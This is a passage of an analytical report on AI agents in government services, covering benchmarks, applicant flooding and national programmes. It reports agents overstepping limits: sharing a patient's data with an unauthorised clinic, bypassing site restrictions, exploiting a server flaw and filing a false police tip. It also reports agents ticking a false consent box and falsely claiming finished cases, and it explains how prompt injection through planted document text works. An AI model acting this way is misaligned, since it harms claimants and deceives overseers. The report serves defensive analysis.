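Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke at least one of the other conditions in 254 (28%) of those 921.

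| Model | Reached the outcomes | Met all four conditions | Met them in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 27.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

An agency that looked only at the first column would choose Claude Opus 5, which leads by a wide margin. In the second column it ties with Grok 4.6, and 47 cases are too few to distinguish the top six models. On pass^3, in the third column, Claude Opus 5 falls behind two models that finish far fewer cases.

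Most of the breaches of permission concerned the patient's consent. In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Claude Opus 5 asked whether it could contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office, and he agreed. It then ticked a box on the form confirming that he had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never raised the subject with him. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic that he had not authorised it to contact, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said the earlier consent covered the booking. In sixteen runs, various models obtained everything this case required, and in all sixteen they made the same false statement on the form.

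### Why the route matters in law

The man in that case would have been on track to get his scooter and might never have complained. But the clinic had received personal data that he had not agreed to share, and delivering the scooter would not undo that. The form also contained a false statement in his name, which he had never seen but might have to explain if an insurer later questioned it.

How a public body reaches a decision often affects whether the decision is lawful. Courts in many countries can set aside a decision that an office reached improperly, even if the office could have reached the same result properly. The judge in the humanities grants case ruled against the government without asking whether ChatGPT's labels were correct. Procedure also protects people whose cases the agent gets wrong. An agent that must confirm a fact with its source before using it will catch some false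 facts, and one that must ask a claimant's permission gives her a chance to say it has the wrong person. However, the rules in BABA-Bench are the researchers' model of good practice rather than the text of any statute, so breaking one in practice would not always be illegal.

Among runs that reached the outcomes, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average and those that did not took 56, so the breaches do not look like shortcuts. The first breach of permission typically came before the halfway point, long before the agent was running out of actions. A model that missed a permission in a case usually missed it again on another attempt, so the breaches were not random slips either. In seven of the hard cases, 52 runs reached every outcome, but none of them was valid. Nearly all the breaches of permission within each of these cases concerned the same permission, so five hundred copies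 of such an agent would violate the same right in every similar case.

Giving the models a guide to obtaining consent helped only a little. All of them could open it, and they did so in 76% of runs. They still breached permission in 29% of the runs in which they read the guide, compared with 39% of those in which they didn't.

A detailed plan worked much better. When the researchers gave two models a permitted route for the particular case, listing each step and the evidence it needed, the share of valid runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. This is encouraging because a benefits office normally sets its own procedure and can write down the route for a standard claim. SPEC, the checklist method tested on the Colorado questions, similarly improved results by making the model list the requirements first. But nobody has a verified route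 for an unusual claim, and handling such claims is the main reason to use an agent instead of ordinary software.

Using less computation could make the problem worse without anyone noticing. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced Muse Spark's reasoning, the share of runs that reached the outcomes fell by 8.5 percentage points, while the share of valid runs fell by 27 points. An office that tracked only finished cases would see only the smaller decline.

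Of the 1,053 runs that did not reach the outcomes, 71% ended because the agent closed the case with work still to do. Reviewers also found 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, but 32% of these came from runs that had not reached all the outcomes. Such claims were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Vasudevan and colleagues did not test any people. Human advocates surely overlook consent sometimes too, and without knowing how often, an agency cannot tell whether replacing them with agents would make things better or worse. The benchmark could help measure this, because the original case files contain the routes that real advocates took, and the same program could grade those routes.

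### Applicants who contradict themselves

People who need help do not always describe their situation clearly. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates such people to test agents that recommend services from a public directory of social services in Indiana. The agent talks to a simulated user, searches 3,971 services by criteria such as place, opening hours, required documents and eligibility, and recommends one for each need. Seven models each held the same 240 conversations. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, recommended exactly the right services in 67.5% of its conversations.

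In half the conversations, no service matched what the user first asked for. The user would accept an alternative, such as a different day, but mentioned it only if the agent asked. All seven models did worse in these conversations. Qwen3.7-Max fell from 82.5% to 52.5%, and GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 55.8%. According to Li and colleagues, many agents gave up when a search found nothing, widened the search too far or lost track of other things the user had told them. When an agent gives up, a claimant is told that no help exists when it does.

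Agents did worse with users who contradicted themselves. One such user might say both that she was free on Thursday morning and that she wasn't, but would give the true answer if the agent asked. GPT-5.4 recommended the right services to 81% of straightforward users and 19% of those who contradicted themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that agents rarely try to resolve a contradiction before searching.

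The test allowed only eight turns per conversation, which may explain part of the drop. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.7 turns with contradictory users, so it may often have run out of turns while still asking questions. The model that did best with these users, a small version of Qwen, scored 50% and took only about four turns. In real use, conversations could run longer. The benchmark also accepts only one service as correct for each need, though in practice a second food bank might do just as well.

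Models also often found the right service without entering all of the user's requirements in the search. Even the best model entered the requirements exactly in only 38.75% of conversations. A recommendation that is right by chance could become wrong when a service changes its opening hours or starts asking for proof of address. The models that decided incomplete unemployment claims also acted without all the necessary information, but here the user had the missing fact and would have supplied it.

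*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines real case notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency that worried it stayed involved with some families for too long. The researchers used a language model, run locally to protect the data, to find notes that showed progress towards the goals in a family's service plan. The model could help caseworkers notice progress and gaps in their work, but it missed developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, and caseworkers most wanted help with those. The model was not an agent, but an agent that looked for neglected work in the same way would probably find the unticked item on the plan and overlook the family whose situation was slowly getting worse.

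### Unintended actions on live government websites

Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents tested a boundary in only 0.7% of steps, and most of these cases involved software that the simulation had blocked. They concluded that agents rarely act outside their mandate and that the near-term risk is omitted work and wrong documents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites and servers while staff were testing or using them. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left unsent, reached data that a site had restricted, got around the limits of its own browsing tool and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the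 White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam and had not reached the police when they later found it in the site's records.

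The police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports the department's complaint that nobody had informed it for months. The spam label kept the harm small, but it also left the police with no reason to look further. A more plausible tip could have wasted days of detectives' time and given a family false hope.

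These incidents are more compatible with the simulation results than they seem. Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The agents in the four simulated offices mostly had no task that a restriction could block, and they had the authority to do everything that was needed. BABA-Bench gave agents both a goal and rules that obstructed it, and breaches were common. The low figure from the simulated offices may therefore reflect how little opportunity the agents had to break rules. The list of incidents shows that such things happen on live government systems, but it gives no rate without the total number of uses, so they could still be very rare.

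Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The second measure is more dependable because it works however the model behaves. A benefits office cannot cut off all of an agent's access if the agent has to query the tax register, but it can allow access to only that register.

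### Weighing the four failures

The failures differ in how easily an office would notice them and whether it could repair the damage. The choice of safeguards in the table is a judgment based on these cases, and no study has tested the safeguards together in a working office.

| Failure | What the office sees | Can it repair the damage? | Most promising safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted work | Nothing, or a report that the case is finished | Usually, but late | Compare the register of open cases with what the agent actually sent or changed |
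| Wrong record | A finished document | Yes, if it can trace who used the figure | Have ordinary software copy and check figures |
| Improper route | A successful case | Not always, since nobody can recall a disclosure | Block the action unless the specific consent is on file |
| Exceeded authority | Often nothing, if it happens on somebody else's system | It varies, and the worst cases have no clear limit | Narrow access rights, and logs that the agent cannot edit |

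Omitted work is probably the most common of the four. It is also the easiest to count, provided the office does not rely on the agent's own reports. An unanswered claim stays in the register, and a claimant who has heard nothing will eventually call. The exception is work that no register lists and nobody calls about, such as finding inequities that appear only when someone compares several files.

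Wrong records and improper routes deserve more attention than their frequency suggests, because an office that measures finished cases will count them as successes. An agent that exceeds its authority could do the most harm in a single incident, but this problem has the best-understood remedy, which is to give the agent no means of taking unauthorized actions, such as altering payments. This works however persistent the agent is.

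An agent that leaves fewer cases unfinished can also complete more of them improperly. Out of 100 cases in BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 would complete about 53 properly and 29 improperly, and leave 18 unfinished. GPT-5.6 Terra would complete about 46 properly and 8 improperly, and leave 46 unfinished. Some of the unfinished cases would contain breaches too. An office with caseworkers who can take over unfinished cases should probably prefer GPT-5.6 Terra, since Claude Opus 5 completes only seven more cases properly but 21 more improperly. An office that has cut those caseworkers will be tempted to choose Claude Opus 5 because it leaves fewer cases unfinished.

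## Applicants who use AI: surges, gaming and planted instructions

An agent that does well on test files can still fail once the public starts writing to it, because applicants use AI too. Many already use it to write more and longer submissions than offices can comfortably read. They could also use it to find out which wording an agent favors. And some may plant instructions for the agent in the documents they send.

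### Eighty-four surges

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. A flood can consist of more requests or of longer and more complicated ones. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents. In 87% of its cases, a chatbot simply made legal-sounding text easy to produce, and people still submitted it by hand.

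A language model with web search listed 2,288 services in 12 countries that AI use might be straining. Further model calls researched each service, and a human reviewer made the final selection. A case counted only if AI could plausibly make requests take less effort, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. The last condition eliminated the most candidates. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and in 58 of them officials themselves named AI as a cause.

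This is decent evidence that something is happening, but poor evidence of how much. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. However, the officials may not be independent because they read the same news, and an overloaded office has a reason to name a cause that supports its request for staff. The method also favours surges that officials can recognise as AI-driven. A clerk may recognise a letter in a chatbot's style but not a tick-box form that AI filled in.

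In the United States, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through a commercial AI-text detector. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), the detector flagged AI-written text in 1% of the documents from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. These figures measure the use of AI, not the number of lawsuits it caused, because some of the people who used it would have sued anyway.

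### The social courts of Hesse

Germany's social courts review decisions on benefits. Claimants pay no court fees and need no lawyer. The annual report of Hesse's higher social court, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026), describes one surge in enough detail to examine it closely.

| Type of case, first-level courts | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
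| Basic income for jobseekers | 3,461 | 4,927 | +42% |
| Social assistance and asylum seekers' benefits | 1,283 | 1,692 | +32% |
| Unemployment insurance and job support | 1,174 | 1,512 | +29% |
| Disability and rehabilitation | 3,056 | 3,504 | +15% |
| Health insurance | 2,798 | 3,117 | +11% |
| Accident insurance | 926 | 924 | 0% |
| All cases, including other types | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |

In the first quarter of 2026 the courts received 6,138 cases, 46% more than a year earlier. Emergency applications, which ask for a quick provisional order, made up 23% of them, up from 15% over the whole of 2025. There were about 1,400 emergency applications in the quarter, compared with 760 in an average quarter of 2025, while ordinary claims rose by only about 9%.

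The judges have no doubt that claimants use AI. They describe unusually long filings with invented facts and false citations. They also say that when a court asks a question, claimants reply with another long text that answers it incompletely and contains new false citations. But accident cases did not rise, although injured workers have access to the same chatbots as jobseekers. The court's partial explanation is that lawyers rarely take basic-income cases because the flat fees are low, so those claimants turn to AI. But hardship would produce much the same pattern, and the court's president also blames rising living costs.

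Welfare groups have another explanation, with one saying that jobcentres, the offices that pay the basic income, have become harsher. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports the groups' finding that emergency cases against jobcentres rose 125% nationwide in the first seven months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. About a third of the lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the decision.

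These figures can't separate the causes. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* notes that the courts do not count AI-written filings. One could check whether a sample of new cases is justified as often as the old ones were. In the eastern state of Saxony, according to Medienservice Sachsen, claimants won 21.2% of the cases judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, but the rate had already been falling since 2022.

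The courts are still functioning. In 2025, Hesse's courts received fewer cases than in any year from 2016 to 2020. With the same number of judges' posts as in 2024, they closed 8% more cases and cut the time to decide emergency applications from 1.5 months to 1.2. The early months of 2026 were much busier, and none of these figures include page counts.

More appeals can also be good. Few Dutch parents objected after a risk model selected their benefit applications, yet officials granted most of the objections in the sample. If objecting had taken ten minutes, the authority might have had to face the problem years earlier.

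### Why valuable and complicated services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues arrange 13 factors in a risk matrix. Five affect how likely a flood of requests is: what agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service's interface, how much effort a request takes, and what a successful one is worth. The other eight affect how much damage a flood does. They include whether software can process simple cases without staff, whether the law obliges the office to answer everything, and whether the budget assumes that many entitled people never apply. The factors come largely from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested whether the matrix predicts floods.

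Suppose an objection to a tax bill would save €400 and has a one-in-five chance of success, so filing it is worth €80 on average. If it takes ten hours to write, filing makes sense only for people who value an hour of their time at less than €8. If a chatbot cuts that to half an hour, filing makes sense for anyone who values an hour at less than €160. A €400 grant with a five-minute form would gain few applicants from AI, because most people who want it already apply. Court claims and tax returns are therefore more exposed to surges than simple services, because their difficulty has been limiting demand.

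### Whom each response keeps out

Governments responded in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures. The last column of the table is a judgment.

| Response | What it reduces | Whom it could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Number of requests | People without spare money, however good their case |
| Digital identity with a limit per person | Mass and repeated filing | People without the required documents or phone, or with several genuine disputes |
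| Word limits and fixed forms | Length | People whose circumstances do not fit the form |
| Appointments in person | Number of requests | Disabled people, carers and shift workers |
| Simpler rules and automatic offers | The need to apply | People whose circumstances are missing from the registers |
| Automated processing | Staff time per request | People with unusual cases that a model misreads |

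Fees are the quickest to introduce. Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom-of-information requests. According to taz, Germany's state justice ministers called in November 2026 for measures against AI-written emergency applications, possibly including a "protective fee". *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the fee as a contribution that applicants would pay towards the cost.

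To charge a fee only for AI-written applications, the court would have to know which ones AI wrote. Detectors make mistakes, and people who write badly gain the most from AI. Hesse's higher court suggests reconsidering free access in general, with legal aid for the poor, as in other German courts. But people claiming a basic income are poor almost by definition, so most would presumably qualify for legal aid. The courts would then have to process their legal-aid applications, which AI can also write.

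British law on information requests takes a better approach. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that, under official guidance, authorities judge whether a request is vexatious by its burden, motive and value, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Netherlands adopted another narrow remedy for objections to property valuations by stopping intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain requests. This removed a commercial motive for mass filing without charging homeowners.

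Word limits address the length of complaints and claims, which fees do not. 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, reports that some British bodies now cap the length of complaints or require a template. Local government lawyers in Britain said most complaints had grown to as much as ten times their former length. NRV (2026), an association of German judges, proposes a friendlier approach that gives claimants easy, assisted digital access to the court. Good questions could draw out the two facts that matter, so the judge would not have to read a hundred pages.

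The most ambitious answer is to stop asking people to make a written case. *The end to governing in prose* (Loosemore, 2026) proposes that the state use what it already knows, with people's consent, to offer them what they seem entitled to and let them correct it. This would remove the reason to flood the office with applications. But it needs rules that a machine can apply, which would remove much of the room for judgment, including judgment that helps people in unusual situations. Such a redesign also takes years, so fees will often come first.

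### Answering machines with machines

In a quarter of the 84 cases, governments responded by introducing their own AI tools, and demand for such tools is growing. In Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026), Christian Löffler, who chairs the judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt, says that AI-written filings of hundreds of pages must not paralyse the courts. His association wants professional AI for judges. Lawyers in the CSU, Bavaria's governing party, called for "equality of arms" at an event reported by Bayerische Staatszeitung, but a court president there insisted that AI must never replace a judge's decision.

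The tools courts want differ in risk. Hesse's court wants software to check that cited judgments exist, which is a lookup and easy to verify. It also wants software to reduce long filings to the essential facts, which is much closer to deciding the case. If a filing runs to 4,000 pages, as some in Germany have, the judge will probably never see what the summary leaves out.

An office under this pressure can drift from having an agent summarise cases to letting it decide them, without ever choosing to. If objections double and staff numbers do not, a caseworker who had 40 minutes for each objection now has 20, and the agent's proposed answer is already on the screen. The office then looks productive again, but reading faster does not supply missing evidence, such as a payslip. In Colorado, fact-finding held up claims more than processing did. An agent that confidently rejects fifty pages of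 assured prose may have established nothing about the claimant.

### Learning what the agent rewards

Applicants who know that a model reads their claims have a reason to write for it. This is harmless when it leads them to add true and relevant facts, as when a woman learns that she should mention her unsafe night shift. It becomes a problem when wording changes the outcome even though the facts are the same.

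The simplest way to exploit an agent's errors is to apply repeatedly. If an agent wrongly approves a bad claim one time in five, at random, then ten attempts produce at least one approval 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Making the agent consistent would stop identical claims from eventually succeeding by chance, but applicants could still reword them, and agents are often sensitive to wording. Someone might even test different versions at home on the same commercial model, so the office would see only the one that worked. Wording that works once is likely to work on every copy of the model, whereas it is harder to learn what will persuade five hundred caseworkers with different habits.

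Coaching would spread wording that succeeds with the agency's agent. Claims-management companies already use templates to submit compensation claims in bulk, in return for a share of the proceeds. A firm that sees thousands of outcomes can learn which wording succeeds, while a person applying alone sees only one outcome. If the agency responds by making its agent stricter, applicants without coaching suffer most.

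There is still little evidence of gaming. An early sign is that contractors asked the developer of the VA's review tool how to keep their contracts. In research funding, Claw Times quotes Rees and Wilsdon's warning in Nature that an agent can produce a proposal "optimized to the funders' brief". In Brazil, Schmitz and colleagues found people trying to obtain disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, a form of fraud that rules about style will not stop.

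The best protection against gaming is to base decisions on facts that an applicant can't change by rewording. An employer's wage record or confirmation from the doctor who supposedly signed a certificate is stronger evidence than a persuasive letter. An agency can then publish its criteria, as public law often requires, because applicants can't change their income by knowing the limit. It can also test the agent with pairs of claims that contain the same facts, one in plain words and one polished by a model. If the outcomes differ, style is influencing the agent's decisions. Where the law requires judgment of an applicant's own account of events, some gaming will still be possible, as it is with human officials.

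### Instructions planted in documents

In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its task and the applicant's documents as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to give them different weight but does not guarantee that it will. For example, a letter attached to a housing claim might include a note to the agent stating that the office has already verified the applicant's income. A human reader would find this strange, but an agent might skip the check.

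The damage from planted instructions depends on what the agent can do. If it only drafts a recommendation, the result may be one wrong draft. If it can open other files or change bank details, one document could expose strangers' data or redirect their money. A landlord or former partner who supplies a document could also plant text that harms the applicant's claim.

Models have become more resistant to planted instructions but are not immune. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test using strong attacks assembled by the security firm Gray Swan. About one in twenty attacks succeeded when the attacker had one attempt, and about a third when the attacker had ten. Stronger models have appeared since, but an office that lets people resubmit applications also gives attackers more attempts.

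Published defences have often proved weaker than first reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

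Even a very good detector makes many errors at the scale of a national agency. Suppose it catches 99% of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of honest documents. Among a million honest documents and 1,000 malicious ones, it would miss 10 attacks and flag 10,000 honest documents. Staff would have to check about ten honest documents for every real attack, and the 10 missed attacks would still reach an agent with its full permissions.

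It is therefore more important to separate documents from the authority to act. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. Another reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break the security rules. In a standard test, this system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

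It would be fairly simple for a benefits office to apply the same principle. The model that reads the lease would return only a few fixed items, such as the rent and the start date, and software would check them before passing them on. The agent would have access to one claimant's file at a time. Only the claimant could change her payment account, after proving her identity, so nothing in an uploaded document could alter it. The same limits would contain actions that an agent takes unprompted. However, a planted passage could still make the reading model return a rent of €900 instead of €600, so important figures need a second source.

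Schmitz and colleagues describe no prompt injection against a public body, but they were looking for surges, which a single doctored letter would not cause. The closest known parallel is in academic publishing. In July 2025 Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. Claimants and fraudsters would have money at stake, whereas those researchers had only a publication to gain. An agency will notice such attempts only if it keeps the original documents and a record of what the AI agent did after reading them.

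## National programmes in the United Arab Emirates, Ukraine and Albania

Some governments have started national programmes while these problems are still unsolved. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants AI agents involved in half of what its federal government does. Ukraine has an agent that obtains certificates for people. Albania has, at least in name, put an agent in charge of public procurement.

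### What the Emirates announced

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as wanting agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The stated aims were to cut costs, raise productivity and speed up services.

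In May the cabinet chose the first services to convert, in broad categories for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry forms a team under its own minister to set the targets and the indicators for judging the change.

In June, 50 federal bodies each received 90 days to work on a first project. The last of the three phases was "implementation planning", according to both Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* and Sharjah24 (2026), so a body that met the deadline would have had a plan but not necessarily a working agent. Middle East AI News nevertheless describes the deadline as one for launching a service. The first phase, which ministers reviewed in September, had consisted of training, surveying services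 and setting priorities. The projects ministries had submitted were to launch in the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) includes the official text, which gives the aim as "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. This wording is weaker than April's, since an agent that summarises files for a caseworker supports a service without deciding anything autonomously.

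### Half of what?

In a May speech reported in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, set separate targets of 50% for public services and 50% for internal operations such as human resources, finance, procurement and audit. Neither the speech nor the November text specifies whether the government will measure the 50% in services, cases or hours of work.

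The share of an agency's work that has been converted can differ greatly depending on whether services or cases are counted. Suppose an agency offers ten services, one of which handles 91,000 cases a year while the other nine handle 1,000 each. If the agency converts five of the small services, it has converted 50% of its services and 5% of its cases. If it converts only the large one, the figures are 10% and 91%. Neither count distinguishes an agent that answers staff questions about annual leave from one that refuses residence permits.

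The accuracy target has a similar problem. The strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, but gives no starting figure. If 95% of outputs are correct now, accuracy cannot rise by 90%. The target could mean removing 90% of the errors, which would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. The target in Al Gergawi's speech is a 100% improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions, which would mean no errors if read the same way.

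| Subject | Target | Result announced by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of agents | 50% of operations, services and procedures | First four agents launched, services surveyed, no percentage |
| Speed | At least 50% less time for operations and for developing strategies | None |
| Accuracy | 90% improvement in outputs | None |
| Staff | Train 80,000 federal employees | Programme under way, no number trained |
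| Infrastructure | At least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure | Shared platform approved, 17 partners announced |

### What already runs

The UAE government launched its first four agents on 20 May 2026. Dubai Protocol lists them as agents for procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support. The procurement agent helps purchasing teams, and the tax agent checks data. The customer agent serves the staff who deal with the public, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). These descriptions suggest that people still make the decisions. The tax agent deserves the closest scrutiny because, if it also influenced which firms the tax authority audits, its role would be much like that of the Dutch risk model.

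Al Gergawi also counted about 140 agentic assistants in use at his own ministry. In September, according to a summary of the official statement (tbreak, 2026), the cabinet approved 32 AI advisors for itself, which analyse policies and draft laws and make recommendations. The advisors may influence many people's rights through legislation, but they do not decide individual cases.

Starting with support work is sensible because a mistake there usually inconveniences a colleague before it harms a claimant. Most of the ten priority areas from the June workshop were also internal, such as facilities management and human resources. Any early successes the programme reports will therefore be weak evidence about agents that decide on permits or housing support.

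### FedAI, Mira and the control tower

Federal bodies are to build and run their agents on FedAI, a shared platform. Its National AI Gateway provides a single secure point of access, and the platform lets one ministry reuse what another has built. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) names one of the 17 partner companies, Arabic.AI, which will supply Arabic-language capabilities, and reports that the full list had not yet been published.

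A common platform has clear safety advantages, because engineers can restrict an agent's access in one place and small ministries do not have to design their own security. But every ministry that reuses an agent also takes on its faults, and having several suppliers would only partly reduce this risk.

FedAI is expected to support Mira, a government assistant due to open in March 2027 to everyone who uses federal services. People will be able to ask for services in their own language and words, which could help those who struggle with forms. The cabinet has ordered all federal bodies to connect their services to it. The headline of Aletihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls Mira the unified and exclusive platform for these services. If "exclusive" means that counters and ordinary web forms will close, a person whom Mira misunderstands may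 have no other way to get a service. In the simulated Indiana conversations, agents did worst with people who contradicted themselves, as some users of any public service do.

The most useful safeguard announced so far is what Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, called a control tower. خليل (2026) reports in *عمر العلماء* that it records what agents in federal services do and how they reach decisions, so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously. Such a record would help an office find everyone affected by a fault, but it cannot by itself establish that a decision was right, and an AI auditor may miss the same errors as the agent.

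### Testing, human authority and appeals

The April plan promised a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance, and the cabinet approved a guide to digital projects that favours feasibility studies and pilots. But the cabinet statements of April, May and November give no pass mark that an agent must reach before going live, and no error rate for agents or the staff they assist.

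The slogan "human leads, AI enables", from an August workshop on strategy and policy, addresses human authority. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that officials at the workshop also discussed frameworks for classifying tasks. These could be important because a good classification would separate work an agent may finish alone from work that needs an official's decision, but the report does not describe the classes. The cabinet statements also do not specify how a person would learn that an agent had decided their case, or who would hear their appeal.

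Ministers' and directors' performance ratings will depend partly on how quickly they adopt agents, and training counts towards employees' promotions. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reports that two central bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, have set themselves a higher target of 75% and offer awards to staff who build effective agents. These incentives can overcome the inertia that stops many government technology projects, but they also encourage ministers to convert whatever is easiest to count and give them little reason to announce that an agent has failed its trial. Each ministry's team also chooses its own indicators, so people whose ratings depend on success choose how to measure it.

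The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has classed the UAE's plan as a hazard. OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the systems could plausibly cause harm in future, though nobody has reported any. The OECD based this classification on the plan's scale and autonomy rather than on a test of any Emirati agent.

### Ukraine's certificates

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched a test version of Diia.AI on Diia, the state's online portal, in September 2025. It used Google's Gemini model and at launch could answer questions about public services and provide one document, a certificate of income, which Ukrainians need for things such as loans and social support.

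Suppose a man who has logged in to the portal types that his bank wants proof of what he earned last year. The language model has to recognise that he needs an income certificate and turn his sentence into a request for one. The rest of the process is conventional. The portal has already identified him, and it takes the figures from the tax authority's records rather than from the model, then delivers the certificate to his account.

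This division limits the damage a model can do. The model may misinterpret his request and order the wrong document or the wrong period, but he will probably notice and ask again. As long as software copies the figures straight from the registry, the model cannot make up his salary. Planted instructions are also less dangerous because the agent does not need to read documents from strangers.

The design achieves this by avoiding the hard part of administration, which is weighing evidence and using discretion. A certificate only repeats what the state has already recorded. If the tax record is wrong, the certificate will be wrong too, and the man must take that up with the tax authority. Even a perfect record with certificates would be little evidence of whether an agent could judge a disputed disability claim. But the design is a good pattern for the simple parts of such a claim, and ministries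 elsewhere could copy it without waiting for better models.

The risk would grow as the agent offered more services. Ordering one certificate too many does little harm, but an agent that can also register a business or change an address could do so by mistake. When most requests in a chat are harmless, people get used to clicking "confirm" without reading.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. By September 2025, it had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement and promised that tenders would be entirely free of corruption.

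The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, but did not appoint the software to an office. Rama therefore remained answerable, and a firm that lost a tender would still have to challenge a public authority run by people. Diella could gain real influence if officials had to follow its scores, but procurement rules, not the title of minister, would have to give those scores legal effect.

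Rama described the transfer of tender decisions to Diella as gradual. When he announced it, the government did not explain how people would supervise the system or what would stop someone from manipulating it. Diella's only demonstrated work by then was helping people obtain documents, which is closer to what Diia.AI does than to what a minister does. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* mentions a lawsuit over the claim that the government used an Albanian actress's likeness for the avatar without her consent.

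In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest while special prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's own tenders. Nobody has suggested that Diella was involved, but the allegations bear on the main argument for it, which is that software cannot take a bribe. The people who write its instructions, choose its data and control its access still can. In the Netherlands, computerisation moved discretion from caseworkers to system designers, and an AI procurement minister would similarly move it to an agency like AKSHI.

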